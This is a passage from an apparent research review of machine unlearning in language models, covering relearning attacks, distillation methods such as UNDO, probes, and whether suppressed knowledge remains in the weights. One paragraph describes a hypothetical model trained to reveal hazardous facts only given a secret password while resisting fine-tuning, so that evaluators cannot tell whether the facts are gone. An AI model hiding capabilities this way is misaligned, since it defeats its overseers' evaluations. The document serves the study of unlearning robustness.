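so the forgotten answer becomes more likely when the two gradients point in similar directions. Yoon and colleagues measured this similarity and found it much higher for the similarly worded questions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a fuller theory based on the same kind of coupling, but the theory covers only knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning, since its approximations don't hold for pretraining.

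The formula alone doesn't explain why the correct name returns instead of some other name. Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrase before the name. They tested this without fine-tuning by giving the unlearned model the start of the answer, from "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City" through the word "is". The model then supplied the correct name about 90% of the time. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that these names were still in the weights.

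Rephrasing the questions exposes a related weakness. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), unlearned models that matched a retrained model on familiar phrasings had a loss on paraphrases 2.82 below the never-learned level. They therefore gave the forgotten facts about seventeen times the probability expected if they had never learned them.

Yoon and colleagues therefore paraphrased the questions in the forget set before unlearning. After 50 steps, neither fine-tuning on the similarly worded set nor supplying the start of the answer recovered anything. This is encouraging, but the fine-tuning questions kept their old phrasing, so they resembled the new forget set much less. An attacker who knew about the paraphrases might do better.

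The evidence about wording is weaker for pretrained knowledge. Yoon and colleagues made Llama 2 unlearn Harry Potter trivia and then fine-tuned it on similarly worded questions about other stories, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" Its answers about Harry Potter improved a lot, whereas fine-tuning on a passage about Harry that contained half the answers had little effect. But some scores rose above those of the original model, so part of the improvement must come from practice at answering trivia questions. Wording also can't be the only factor, because pretrained facts came back even when Deeb and Roger unlearned plain sentences and fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

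### Why unrelated data cannot restore a fact that was never there

The controls that scored 0% illustrate a general argument about information. Let $R$ be the text that remains after filtering, and let $Y$ be an answer that the filter was meant to keep out.

The filtered model's weights are the result of a computation on $R$ and some random choices, such as the initial weights. The random choices have nothing to do with $Y$, so the weights can't contain any information about $Y$ beyond what $R$ contains. Fine-tuning is another computation, which takes these weights and some new data $D$ as inputs. Its result, $\theta'$, therefore satisfies

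$$I(\theta'; Y) \le I(R, D; Y)$$

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about something outside it. If $R$ and $D$ together contain no information about the answer, the fine-tuned model can't do better than guessing, whatever the learning rate, number of steps or algorithm.

The filtered corpus and the fine-tuning data can together imply a fact that neither implies alone. Suppose the corpus contains the fact that Beats Music and iTunes have the same owner, and the fine-tuning data includes the fact that Apple owns iTunes. Together, these imply that Apple owns Beats Music.

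An unlearned model has no such guarantee, because pretraining used the forget set to update its weights. Unlearning uses the forget set again, which can leave another trace. For example, gradient difference can push the probability of "Apple" as the owner of Beats Music far below those of other companies. An attacker could then find the owner by looking for the company with an unusually low probability. By Deeb and Roger's definition, such a model still contains the fact, even if it has lost every link it used to recall that fact.

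The argument explains why fine-tuning on WikiText didn't give O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models the missing knowledge. It doesn't explain why those models were still behind after 10,000 steps on biology papers, because $D$ then contained that knowledge and the argument doesn't cover how quickly a model can learn new facts.

In practice, $R$ is rarely free of information about $Y$. Even O'Brien and colleagues' filter missed some relevant documents, and a model may learn a fact from a single missed document if it is repeated often enough or the model is large enough. Fine-tuning on other facts could then make the model recall that fact, as in an unlearned model.

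Facts can also imply one another. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and store facts such as who was born where as relations between vectors. Models retrained without the deleted facts regained some of them while training on other true facts, because the rest of the graph made the deleted facts predictable. With one existing unlearning method on a standard graph, 76% of the knowledge that deletion should have removed came back, beyond what the retrained model regained.

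### When nothing comes back

If fine-tuning brings back facts that are independent of the ones it teaches, the weights must have contained them, but a failure to bring them back may only mean that the attack was the wrong one. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) unlearns groups of facts in stages. In its multiple-choice results, fine-tuning on the third group of dates recovered none of the first group, while fine-tuning on the second group gave a recovery rate of 42% for the first, so an attacker who had only the third group would have wrongly concluded that the first was gone.

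Hu and colleagues found something similar with RMU. Ordinary fine-tuning restored most of the model's multiple-choice accuracy but hardly improved its written answers. The average rating of those answers was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.89 after it, and 2.24 after fine-tuning. When they zeroed the weights of the layer RMU had corrupted and then fine-tuned the model, the rating reached 4.84. Deeb and Roger likewise found that RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, failed once they searched widely enough for a good learning rate.

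Suppose a developer trains a model to reveal hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a secret password, and makes this behaviour withstand fine-tuning. Attackers without the password could fine-tune on T as much as they liked and recover nothing on V, even with full access to the weights. Yet the developer could get every fact by typing the password. If the developer used the same method without a password, the test would give the same result, and it would be hard to know whether the facts were still in the model.

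No known suppression method resists fine-tuning this well, so failing to recover anything after a wide search is still reasonable evidence of removal. That evidence will weaken if methods for resisting fine-tuning improve. For a filtered model, the evidence of absence comes from the contents of the training corpus, so it doesn't depend on how good the attacks are.

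## Do two models that behave alike relearn at the same speed?

Two models that behave alike can relearn at different speeds. Lee and colleagues trained two small networks to give almost the same outputs as an oracle model that had never learned Korean, then fine-tuned all three on Korean text. One of the two networks had learned Korean before the copying began, and it improved much faster than the other two models. Most unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned something. In this experiment, achieving that almost perfectly gave little protection against fine-tuning.

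### Copying a model that never learned Korean

The team pretrained its own models to control what each one had learned. In the language experiment, the reference model had about 100 million parameters and a scaled-down version of the architecture of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. It trained on a billion tokens of English (the retain set) and a billion of Korean (the forget set). The oracle had the same architecture but trained only on the English. These were weak models. The reference model's loss on English was 4.94, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 0.7%.

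The arithmetic experiment used models with about 300 million parameters. The reference model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with English web text. The oracle's training data had more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems. Before any unlearning, the reference model got about 87% of the problems right, both for the operations to be retained and for those to be unlearned.

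Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy each oracle. One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. At every position in the text, the student's loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the oracle's predictions to its own:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_v p_{\text{oracle}}(v) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so the student has to match the oracle's whole distribution, not only its most likely token. The text included the forget set, so the students also copied the oracle's poor predictions on Korean. By the end, the divergence was close to zero for both students in both experiments.

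This was far more training than unlearning normally involves. In the language experiment, the students trained once on the whole English and Korean corpus, with the same peak learning rate as in pretraining. The team's ordinary unlearning runs on Korean took 100 to 500 steps. If relearning is fast only because unlearning is too brief, the student that started from the reference model should have relearned slowly.

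To test this, the team fine-tuned the students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean and 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001 and tested each model every five steps. At each test, they recorded the best result from any of the ten rates. This makes the attack slightly stronger than a real one, because a real attacker can't switch between runs partway through.

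The student that started from the reference model relearned quickly in both experiments. The student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle, so copying the oracle doesn't by itself make a model relearn quickly. The order of relearning speed was the same at every learning rate.

Even the slow models soon learned some of what they lacked. The arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached about 50% accuracy on them under the strongest attack. The problems used whole numbers up to 20, which gives only 400 products, so a model can answer many of them by memorising a small table. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had much more to learn from their biology papers.

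### Equal errors, unequal gradients

It may seem odd that two models with the same outputs should learn at different speeds from the same data. In a linear model it would be impossible. Let $z_\theta(x)$ be the scores that a model turns into probabilities, and let $J_\theta(x)$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. One small gradient step on a training example $x'$ with correct answer $y'$ changes the scores on another input $x$ by about

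$$\Delta z(x) \approx -\eta \, J_\theta(x) \, J_\theta(x')^{\top} \big(p_\theta(x') - y'\big)$$

The last factor is the model's error, its predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Two models with identical outputs make identical errors, so if the learning rate is also the same, only the $J$ terms, which measure how strongly each weight affects the outputs, can differ. In a linear model, $J$ depends only on the input, so two linear models with the same outputs on the forget set will still match at every step of relearning. In a deep network, $J$ also depends on the current weights, so two networks that start with the same outputs can relearn at different speeds.

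(The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Lee and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, but the gradients still depend on the weights in the same way.)

So small updates to the weights must have improved Korean more in the student that had once learned it. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was an intact representation behind a suppressed readout, a mostly complete circuit, or something else. Lee and colleagues didn't report how far the weights had moved during the copying or what a linear probe could detect in them.

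In a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee attributes the fast relearning to inherited structure. In Lee's view, training had organised the reference model's weights around predicting both languages, and fine-tuning only has to reconnect that structure to the output. Lee admits to having no formal argument that this must be true. The explanation seems likely to only restate the result unless someone can identify the structure.

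The experiment also lacks a control for the amount of training. The fast student had more training than the slow one because it went through pretraining before it copied the oracle, and perhaps more training helps a network learn any new language faster. A model pretrained on English and Arabic, then trained to copy the same oracle, would settle this. If it learned Korean as slowly as the oracle did, the fast student's advantage would have to come from Korean in particular.

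Another possible objection is that the students only nearly matched the oracle. These students copied the oracle across about a billion tokens of varied Korean text, so this is less of a concern than in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, where the match held only for familiar phrasings. The students could still disagree with the oracle in rare cases despite an average divergence near zero, but those disagreements would have to matter a great deal to explain such a large gap in relearning speed.

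Other experiments suggest that training history can matter even when behaviour doesn't reveal it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets, changing only when the models learned to refuse unsafe requests. They then trained the refusals away. For two of the Llama models, versions that began with nearly identical predictions soon diverged. Refusals were usually hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, found that pairs of small image classifiers with different training histories still had different internal representations after 50,000 identical updates, even though their accuracy was almost equal.

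Yu and colleagues also prove that, in linear models with spare parameters, gradient ascent exponentially increases the differences between two models with different training histories. The proof assumes that the models already differ on the forget set. Relearning uses gradient descent, which shrinks such differences in a linear model if the steps are small enough. So the theorem helps explain why unlearning is unpredictable, but not why relearning is fast.

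### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who had an oracle could simply release it, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with an unlearned model, which a developer can make. They used gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to suppress either Korean or multiplication and division. Then they trained a randomly initialised student to copy the unlearned model's outputs on the whole pretraining corpus, including the forget set.

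The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The reason is clearest for maximum entropy, which raised the reference model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 but its loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Giving each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability produces a loss of 12.45, so the teacher's predictions on Korean text were almost uniform.

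For each token $v$, the derivative of the student's loss with respect to its score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = q_v - p_v$$

where $q_v$ is the student's probability and $p_v$ the teacher's. In ordinary pretraining, $p_v$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for the rest, so every position teaches the model a little Korean. With the unlearned teacher, $p_v$ is about 1/256,000 for every token. The student processes a billion tokens of Korean with almost no indication of which token should follow. The teacher's weights may still contain a great deal of Korean, but the student learns only from its outputs.

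Gradient difference leaks little information about the correct token to the student, even though it gives that token an unusually low probability. It pushed the loss on Korean to about 35, which puts the probability below one in a quadrillion. But the derivative depends on the difference between probabilities, and the difference between one in a quadrillion and one in a billion is negligible.

When a teacher's knowledge is poorly suppressed, some of it seems to pass to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of the forgotten problems right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. The maximum-entropy teacher got 1.3% of the forgotten problems right and 80% of the addition and subtraction problems. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but it relearned faster than the students of the other two methods.

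A teacher can also reveal forgotten knowledge on harmless text. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Apple bought Shazam", and unlearning has stopped the teacher from completing "Beats Music is owned by". After "Apple bought", the teacher may still give "Beats" a fairly high probability, and a student that copies the teacher's probabilities will learn the connection between Apple and Beats. A filtered model could train on the same sentence and learn only about Shazam.

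In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that took 50,000 examples to learn. They then trained a student to copy the teacher's probabilities on word lists and answers to general instructions, after removing all digits from the text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The predictions of a student trained only on the teacher's chosen words explained none of it.

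That student and teacher started from the same base model, whereas Lee and colleagues' students started from random weights, and the difference appears to matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used number sequences to pass preferences for particular animals from teacher to student. Among the runs that beat every control, the student's probability for the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when student and teacher shared a base model. It rose by 0.8 points when their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data differed. So a fresh start blocks most, but not all, of this transfer, at least for simple preferences. It's unclear how much of this applies to unlearning, because the teachers in these experiments showed their skills and preferences when prompted, and an unlearned teacher doesn't.

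### Damaging the old weights instead of discarding them

Distillation into a fresh network took as many update steps as pretraining. It saved labelling, since the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, but it saved little compute. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

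$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ contains random weights like those of a new network, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a new random network. The team mostly used $\beta = 0.1$. With that value and $\alpha = 0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random weight. Distillation continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

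More damage made the models more durable, but repairing them took more compute. In the language experiment, durability rose roughly linearly with compute, and about 30% of the compute needed for retraining gave about half of the extra durability that filtering gives. In the arithmetic experiment, the damage made little difference until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the compute.

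The size of the noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without adding any noise could also work. Shrinking alone erases nothing, since dividing the weights by $1-\alpha$ restores the unlearned model, so the lasting change must happen during distillation. Shrinking disrupts the whole network at once. For example, an attention score depends on the product of two weight matrices, so at $\alpha = 0.6$ it falls to roughly 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of its old value. Distillation then repairs the abilities that appear in the teacher's outputs. Matching those outputs doesn't require the student to recover its Korean, and repairing its English probably overwrites part of the Korean that remained.

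UNDO's student starts out related to its teacher, which may be a weakness. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) sets out to extend a theory that a student that starts close enough to its teacher will acquire the teacher's traits. If so, distillation could restore some hidden ability along with the visible ones, especially when $\alpha$ is small. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, but their results are compatible with it.

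UNDO did less well on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion parameters. The team used it to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that the WMDP tests cover, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. These models relearned more slowly than models treated only with maximum entropy or RMU. But they scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and once the team accounted for that loss, UNDO was about as good as other methods designed to resist relearning. The models may also have relearned more slowly partly because they were weaker overall.

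Stronger damage was not practical because the student recovered less as $\alpha$ increased. The original Gemma scored 55% on MMLU, and the student reached 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% at 0.35, and 25%, the rate for guessing, at 0.6. Lee and colleagues attribute the weak recovery to too little training. Their budget limited distillation to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's pretraining. At $\alpha = 0.6$, their small models had needed 20 to 35% of their pretraining data to recover, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens.

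## What remains inside a model after unlearning?

Most unlearned models seem to keep much of the knowledge they no longer show, in a form that depends on the unlearning method. After circuit breaking, a simple classifier can still read correct answers from a model's internal activity. After RMU it mostly can't, even though fine-tuning soon brings the answers back. Lee and colleagues' distillation experiment showed that a network's history affects how fast it relearns, but finding out what that history left behind requires looking inside the network.

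### Reading an answer from internal activity

A linear probe takes the vector $h$ for one token at one layer and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, while the language model stays frozen. If the model's vectors have 4096 entries, the probe has 4097 numbers to learn.

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical probing method. The method pairs each question with a right answer and a wrong one, preferably a wrong answer that the model generated, and takes the vector at the last token. It then trains a separate probe for each layer to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and tests the best layer's probe on new questions. In the running example, the probe could be trained on statements about other companies and then tested on the vectors for "Beats Music is owned by Apple" and "Beats Music is owned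 by Sony". A higher $p$ for Apple would suggest that the vectors contain information about the owner.

A probe may score well by measuring question length or fitting noise, rather than by detecting what a model knows. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used probes to separate questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer from questions it couldn't. The best probe, halfway up the network, had an AUC of 0.953, which means a 95% chance of ranking a random known question above a random unknown one. Question length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance (0.5), so neither length nor noise explains the best probe's score.

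Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how this could happen at the last layer, where the model computes a score for every token as $Wh + b$. Suppose that moving $h$ along some direction $v$ raises every score by the same amount, $\lambda$ per unit. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them, so

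$$\text{softmax}(W(h + tv) + b) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b + t\lambda\mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

for any distance $t$. A fact stored along $v$ would have no effect on the next token, yet a probe could read it perfectly. This proves that output and representation can come apart, not that unlearning makes them do so.

One way to test whether a model uses a direction in its activity is to add that direction and see whether its answers change. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) derived a direction by taking the vector at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question and averaging the difference between right and wrong options. The option farthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises. Adding the direction to a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, against 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore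 influences answers, but removing it didn't establish that the model needs it.

A probe's accuracy can also come from the probe itself rather than from knowledge left in the model. When a model gives deliberately wrong answers to questions with two options, a probe can find the right answer by detecting what the model is about to output and choosing the opposite. One of Dingeto's probes scored 98.5% this way, but fell to chance when it was trained on honest answers and tested on false ones. A probe trained on the forgotten facts can succeed even more easily, by learning them itself.

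Luo and colleagues found that outputs change before representations do. They fine-tuned models on sequences from an artificial grammar with some of its rules deleted. They then trained a probe to identify symbols produced by the kept rules and tested it on the same symbols where a deleted rule had produced them. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented both cases in the same way.

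### The same probe on a model that never learned

The best control is to run the same probe on a filtered model, which shows how well the probe does when the knowledge was never there. O'Brien and colleagues' public models would suit this well, but no one seems to have published such a comparison using them. The closest substitute comes from image classifiers.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained networks to sort photographs into ten classes and then made them forget one class, airplanes. They also trained networks from scratch without airplanes. They probed the networks by training a new final layer on all ten classes while keeping the other layers frozen. The probe identified 98% of airplanes when applied to the original network and 45% when applied to the one trained without them. The 45% has to come from general visual features and from what the probe learned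 about airplanes during its own training. Using the 10% expected from guessing as the baseline would therefore wrongly suggest that the network trained without airplanes had retained knowledge of them.

Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on five airplane pictures until they recognised at least 90% of new ones. For the retrained networks and four unlearning methods, the results were:

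| Network | Airplanes found by the probe | Epochs to relearn | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without airplanes | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 46% | 4–5 | 0% |
| SSD | 70% | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 75% | Not within the budget | – |

Before relearning, all four unlearned networks recognised almost no airplanes with their own final layers. SSD and POUR-D fit the readout account well. Their probe scores lie about halfway between those of the retrained and original networks, and both relearned faster than the retrained networks.

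The other two networks don't fit this pattern, so a probe score on its own is a poor guide to relearning speed. The Amnesiac network had the most readable information of the four and never relearned. The SCRUB network's probe score was almost the same as a retrained network's, yet it reached the target in five epochs. But its accuracy on every other class had dropped to zero, so it had probably just started classifying everything as an airplane.

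The baseline matters for language models too. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested a model trained on the TOFU benchmark's invented authors, excluding the forget set. The model still gave a considerable number of the forget-set answers, presumably because the remaining authors made them guessable.

### A signal below a threshold

Jain and colleagues' wrapper idea (2023) was about fine-tuning in general. Hong and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about unlearning and looked for traces of particular concepts in the weights. Later work supports the general idea, but the wrapper depends a lot on which parts of the network can change.

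Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 numbers, each the strength of one feature, into four, and then reconstructs the original 16. The output for a feature B is

$$\hat{x}_B = \max(0,\; u \cdot h + b)$$

The team then trained the network to keep this output near zero while still reconstructing the other features. At first they froze the compression step, so training could change only the readout.

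Suppose the score inside the brackets is 0.4 when B is present and 0 when it's absent. If training lowers the bias $b$ by 0.6, the scores become −0.2 and −0.6, and the output is zero in both cases. The scores still differ by 0.4, so restoring $b$ would make the outputs differ again.

Something close to this happened in 100 networks in which B shared an axis with another feature, A. Suppression lowered the AUC for detecting B to 0.505, and restoring the one bias raised it to 0.815. The recovery was partial. In a matched set of 30 such networks, the AUC had been 0.853 before suppression. With the threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

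Samanta and colleagues also tried an intervention that made negative scores positive. B's output rose sharply, but the AUC fell to 0.159, well below chance, because the output now responded more strongly to A than to B. Similarly, a model that starts producing more confident answers in a relearning test hasn't necessarily regained the knowledge behind them.

Freezing the compression step guaranteed that the representation would survive, so the variations are better evidence of when information is lost rather than hidden. With another trainable layer in between, restoring the bias raised the AUC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. When a smooth function replaced the hard threshold, suppression made B's output about twenty times smaller but left the AUC at 0.85, so the information was still visible in the output.

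When the compression step could also train, B's contribution to the four numbers shrank by about 99%, and restoring the bias achieved nothing. A linear probe fell to 0.511, near chance. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still reached 0.722, so some information remained that the linear probe missed. Adding a little noise reduced the tree probe to chance too, which suggests that the remaining information was very faint.

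Training only the other 15 outputs also shrank B's contribution, even with no penalty on B. Sixteen features have to share four numbers, so B disturbs the reconstruction of the others, and gradient descent reduces the disturbance. When the team set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution didn't shrink. Retain training in a language model might erase some knowledge in the same way, but a language model has thousands of numbers per token, so there is much less need to free up space. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave like their network.

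### Neurons that work against an answer

In language models, unlearning could weaken the neurons that support an answer or strengthen others that oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured both. They define a neuron's influence on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activity. A positive value means that the neuron's activity makes the answer more likely, and a negative value means the opposite. They had Llama 3.2 3B unlearn facts about celebrities. With most methods, opposing influence grew considerably more than supporting influence shrank.

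Influence in this sense is a slope that describes only small changes in activity, so it can't show that a neuron stores a fact. Yang and colleagues got better evidence by trying to prevent the hiding. They added a penalty on new opposing influence to gradient difference, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. Llama got 48% of these right without the penalty and 15% with it. For Qwen 2.5, the penalty reduced the figure from 28% to 5%. After fine-tuning on three tenths of the facts, however, Qwen still recovered 29% with the penalty, against 43% without it.

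The low recovery rates may reflect mostly luck rather than retained knowledge. The team stopped unlearning once accuracy reached 33%, apparently the rate expected from guessing, but the models scored 0% on the facts used to measure recovery. This suggests that the team measured recovery only on facts the models got wrong after unlearning. If so, fine-tuning could turn some of those wrong guesses into right ones by chance, and a recovery rate of 15% would be hard to distinguish from no real recovery.

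Relearning also depends on factors other than opposing neurons. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten while keeping the model close to the original. It had no penalty on opposing neurons, yet the Llama model unlearned with it recovered only 18%.

### Recovering answers by prompt alone

When fine-tuning recovers an answer, one can always object that it has made a new model. A prompt changes no weights, so if a better prompt recovers an answer that nobody could guess, the unlearned model must have contained it.

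In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) identified the words in each question that mattered most to the original model by removing one word at a time and measuring how much less likely the original answer became. Unlearning often changed which words mattered. On questions about news, the important words stayed roughly the same in 70% of the cases where the model still answered correctly, and in 35% of the cases where it had forgotten.

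The team then added a short instruction to the question, such as "Focus on" followed by some of the words that had mattered before unlearning. This recovered an average of 51% of forgotten answers about news and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books across six unlearning methods. These recoveries suggest that recall can also fail before the readout, because the question no longer activates a fact the model still stores.

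The results vary widely by method. On news, the added instruction recovered 83% of answers after task-vector unlearning and 9.5% after RMU. Task-vector unlearning subtracts the weight change that extra training on the forget set would cause.

Zhang and colleagues tried several sets of words per question, which made a lucky correct answer more likely. On the multiple-choice WMDP questions, recovery was between 40% and 65% for five of the methods, but three independent guesses among four options would include the right one 58% of the time. The news and book answers are harder to guess, though sometimes only slightly. In one case, the model was meant to forget a pay rise of 6.5%, and after unlearning it output 7%. A model never trained on the articles would have been a useful control. An attacker would also need to find the right words without the original model.

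### Models too damaged to relearn

When fine-tuning brings nothing back, the model may simply be broken. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for this by measuring how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. For weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of $N$ texts, they compute

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \left( \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

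where $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$. Their structural measure, CoFi, is the relative change in the whole list of sensitivities after unlearning, $\lVert F' - F \rVert / \lVert F \rVert$. They calculate it separately for the forget text, for closely related text and for Wikipedia articles.

They then ran the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which fell into three groups:

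| Condition after unlearning | Shift on forget text | Shift on Wikipedia | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed (3 models) | Up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | About 0 points |
| Changed but working (5 models) | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 6–30 points |
| Broken (3 models) | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0–1 points |

The broken models had lost most of their general ability, and their perplexity on Wikipedia, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. The relearning attack was too short to repair that much damage, so these models would look the most durable in a test that measured only relearning. The barely changed models also regained no knowledge, because they had not lost any.

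Across all 11 models, a larger shift on the forget text went with more recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Much of that correlation comes from the three models with nothing to regain, which weakens the evidence. Among the five working models, Adaptive-RMU regained the most, although it shifted less than ordinary RMU. A model also can't regain more than it lost, and one of the five had lost only 9% of its accuracy on the forget questions, while Adaptive-RMU had lost 54%. The correlation still counts against treating a large internal change as a sign of lasting removal.

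Gradient difference was among the methods that broke the model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, it left Llama with 81% accuracy on retained facts, and nearly half of the tested facts came back. A developer could therefore make gradient difference look durable just by running it too long.

### A masked readout for some methods only

The readout account seems to fit circuit breaking best, although that method targets representations directly. Dingeto tested a circuit-broken version of Gemma 2 9B that another team had built to study hidden abilities. The recognition test identified the right option for 90% of the questions whose answers were suppressed, compared with about 30% for questions whose answers the model lacked. Rerouting the model's activity left the distinction between right and wrong options easy to read.

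RMU had the opposite effect. In Gemma, it lowered the test's accuracy from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, RMU and NPO lowered biology accuracy to 36% and 38%, respectively. NPO acts only on outputs, so under the readout account it should have left the representation intact. In Zephyr 7B, NPO left accuracy at 51%, so the effect varies between models. The baseline is a set of questions the model couldn't answer, not a filtered model, and the cleanest RMU result comes from a single run.

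The knowledge may still be in the weights despite RMU's low score. In the unmodified Gemma, the recognition signal is absent from the early layers and strongest around layer 24 of 43. If RMU scrambles the activity before that point, the signal can't form, even if the weights that store the facts are unchanged. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could recover facts after RMU, and why Hu, Fu and colleagues got better written answers by zeroing the corrupted layer before fine-tuning. RMU seems to interrupt recall rather than mask a finished answer.

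Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that hidden activity contains much more information than linear classifiers find, including after RMU. They trained a copy of the model's output layer to produce forgotten answers from the activity at each layer, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. These decoders recovered substantial information after every unlearning method they tried. But for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each decoder has about 131 million weights, and the team reports no test on a model that never had the knowledge, so some of what they call leakage may be what the decoder itself learned in training.

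Their most convincing case is the exact text of news articles. NPO lowered the model's score for reproducing this text from 56.3 to 0.3, yet the decoders still recovered significant passages from several layers. The team then trained a model both to forget and to defeat the decoders. After 75 steps of relearning, its score for exact text was 26.8, compared with 41.5 for ordinary NPO. On the invented authors in TOFU, however, both models ended at 20.4, although the one trained against the decoders had started lower. If readable information were the main cause of fast relearning, removing it should have slowed relearning there too.

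## Why does training silence an ability before it erases it?

Silencing an ability takes only a small change to the weights, and training makes that change quickly because successive batches push in the same direction. Erasing the representations behind the ability seems to require no such push, but it takes longer because random changes from many batches degrade them slowly. Luo and colleagues reached this conclusion by fine-tuning models on a narrower set of data, without any unlearning method. Unlearning runs are usually short, so many of them probably stop before the representations have degraded much, which would explain why so much knowledge survives.

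### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues generated text from an artificial grammar so that they could tell exactly which rules a model had learned. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, which leaves 16 symbols that serve as the tokens. Every symbol has six rules at each level, so six pairs can stand for it, a little like synonyms. No pair stands for two symbols, so each sequence has only one derivation. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences (24 × 6<sup>15</sup>).

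The team trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token, for a million steps of 128 new sequences each. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences from the smaller grammar for up to ten million steps. The deleted rules stopped appearing in the data, but the loss had no special penalty for them.

Suppose the pairs "A B" and "C D" both stand for the symbol K, and the rule that produces "C D" is deleted. The model might stop writing "C D" but still treat it as K in its input. The experiment measured the ability to write the pair separately from the ability to interpret it.

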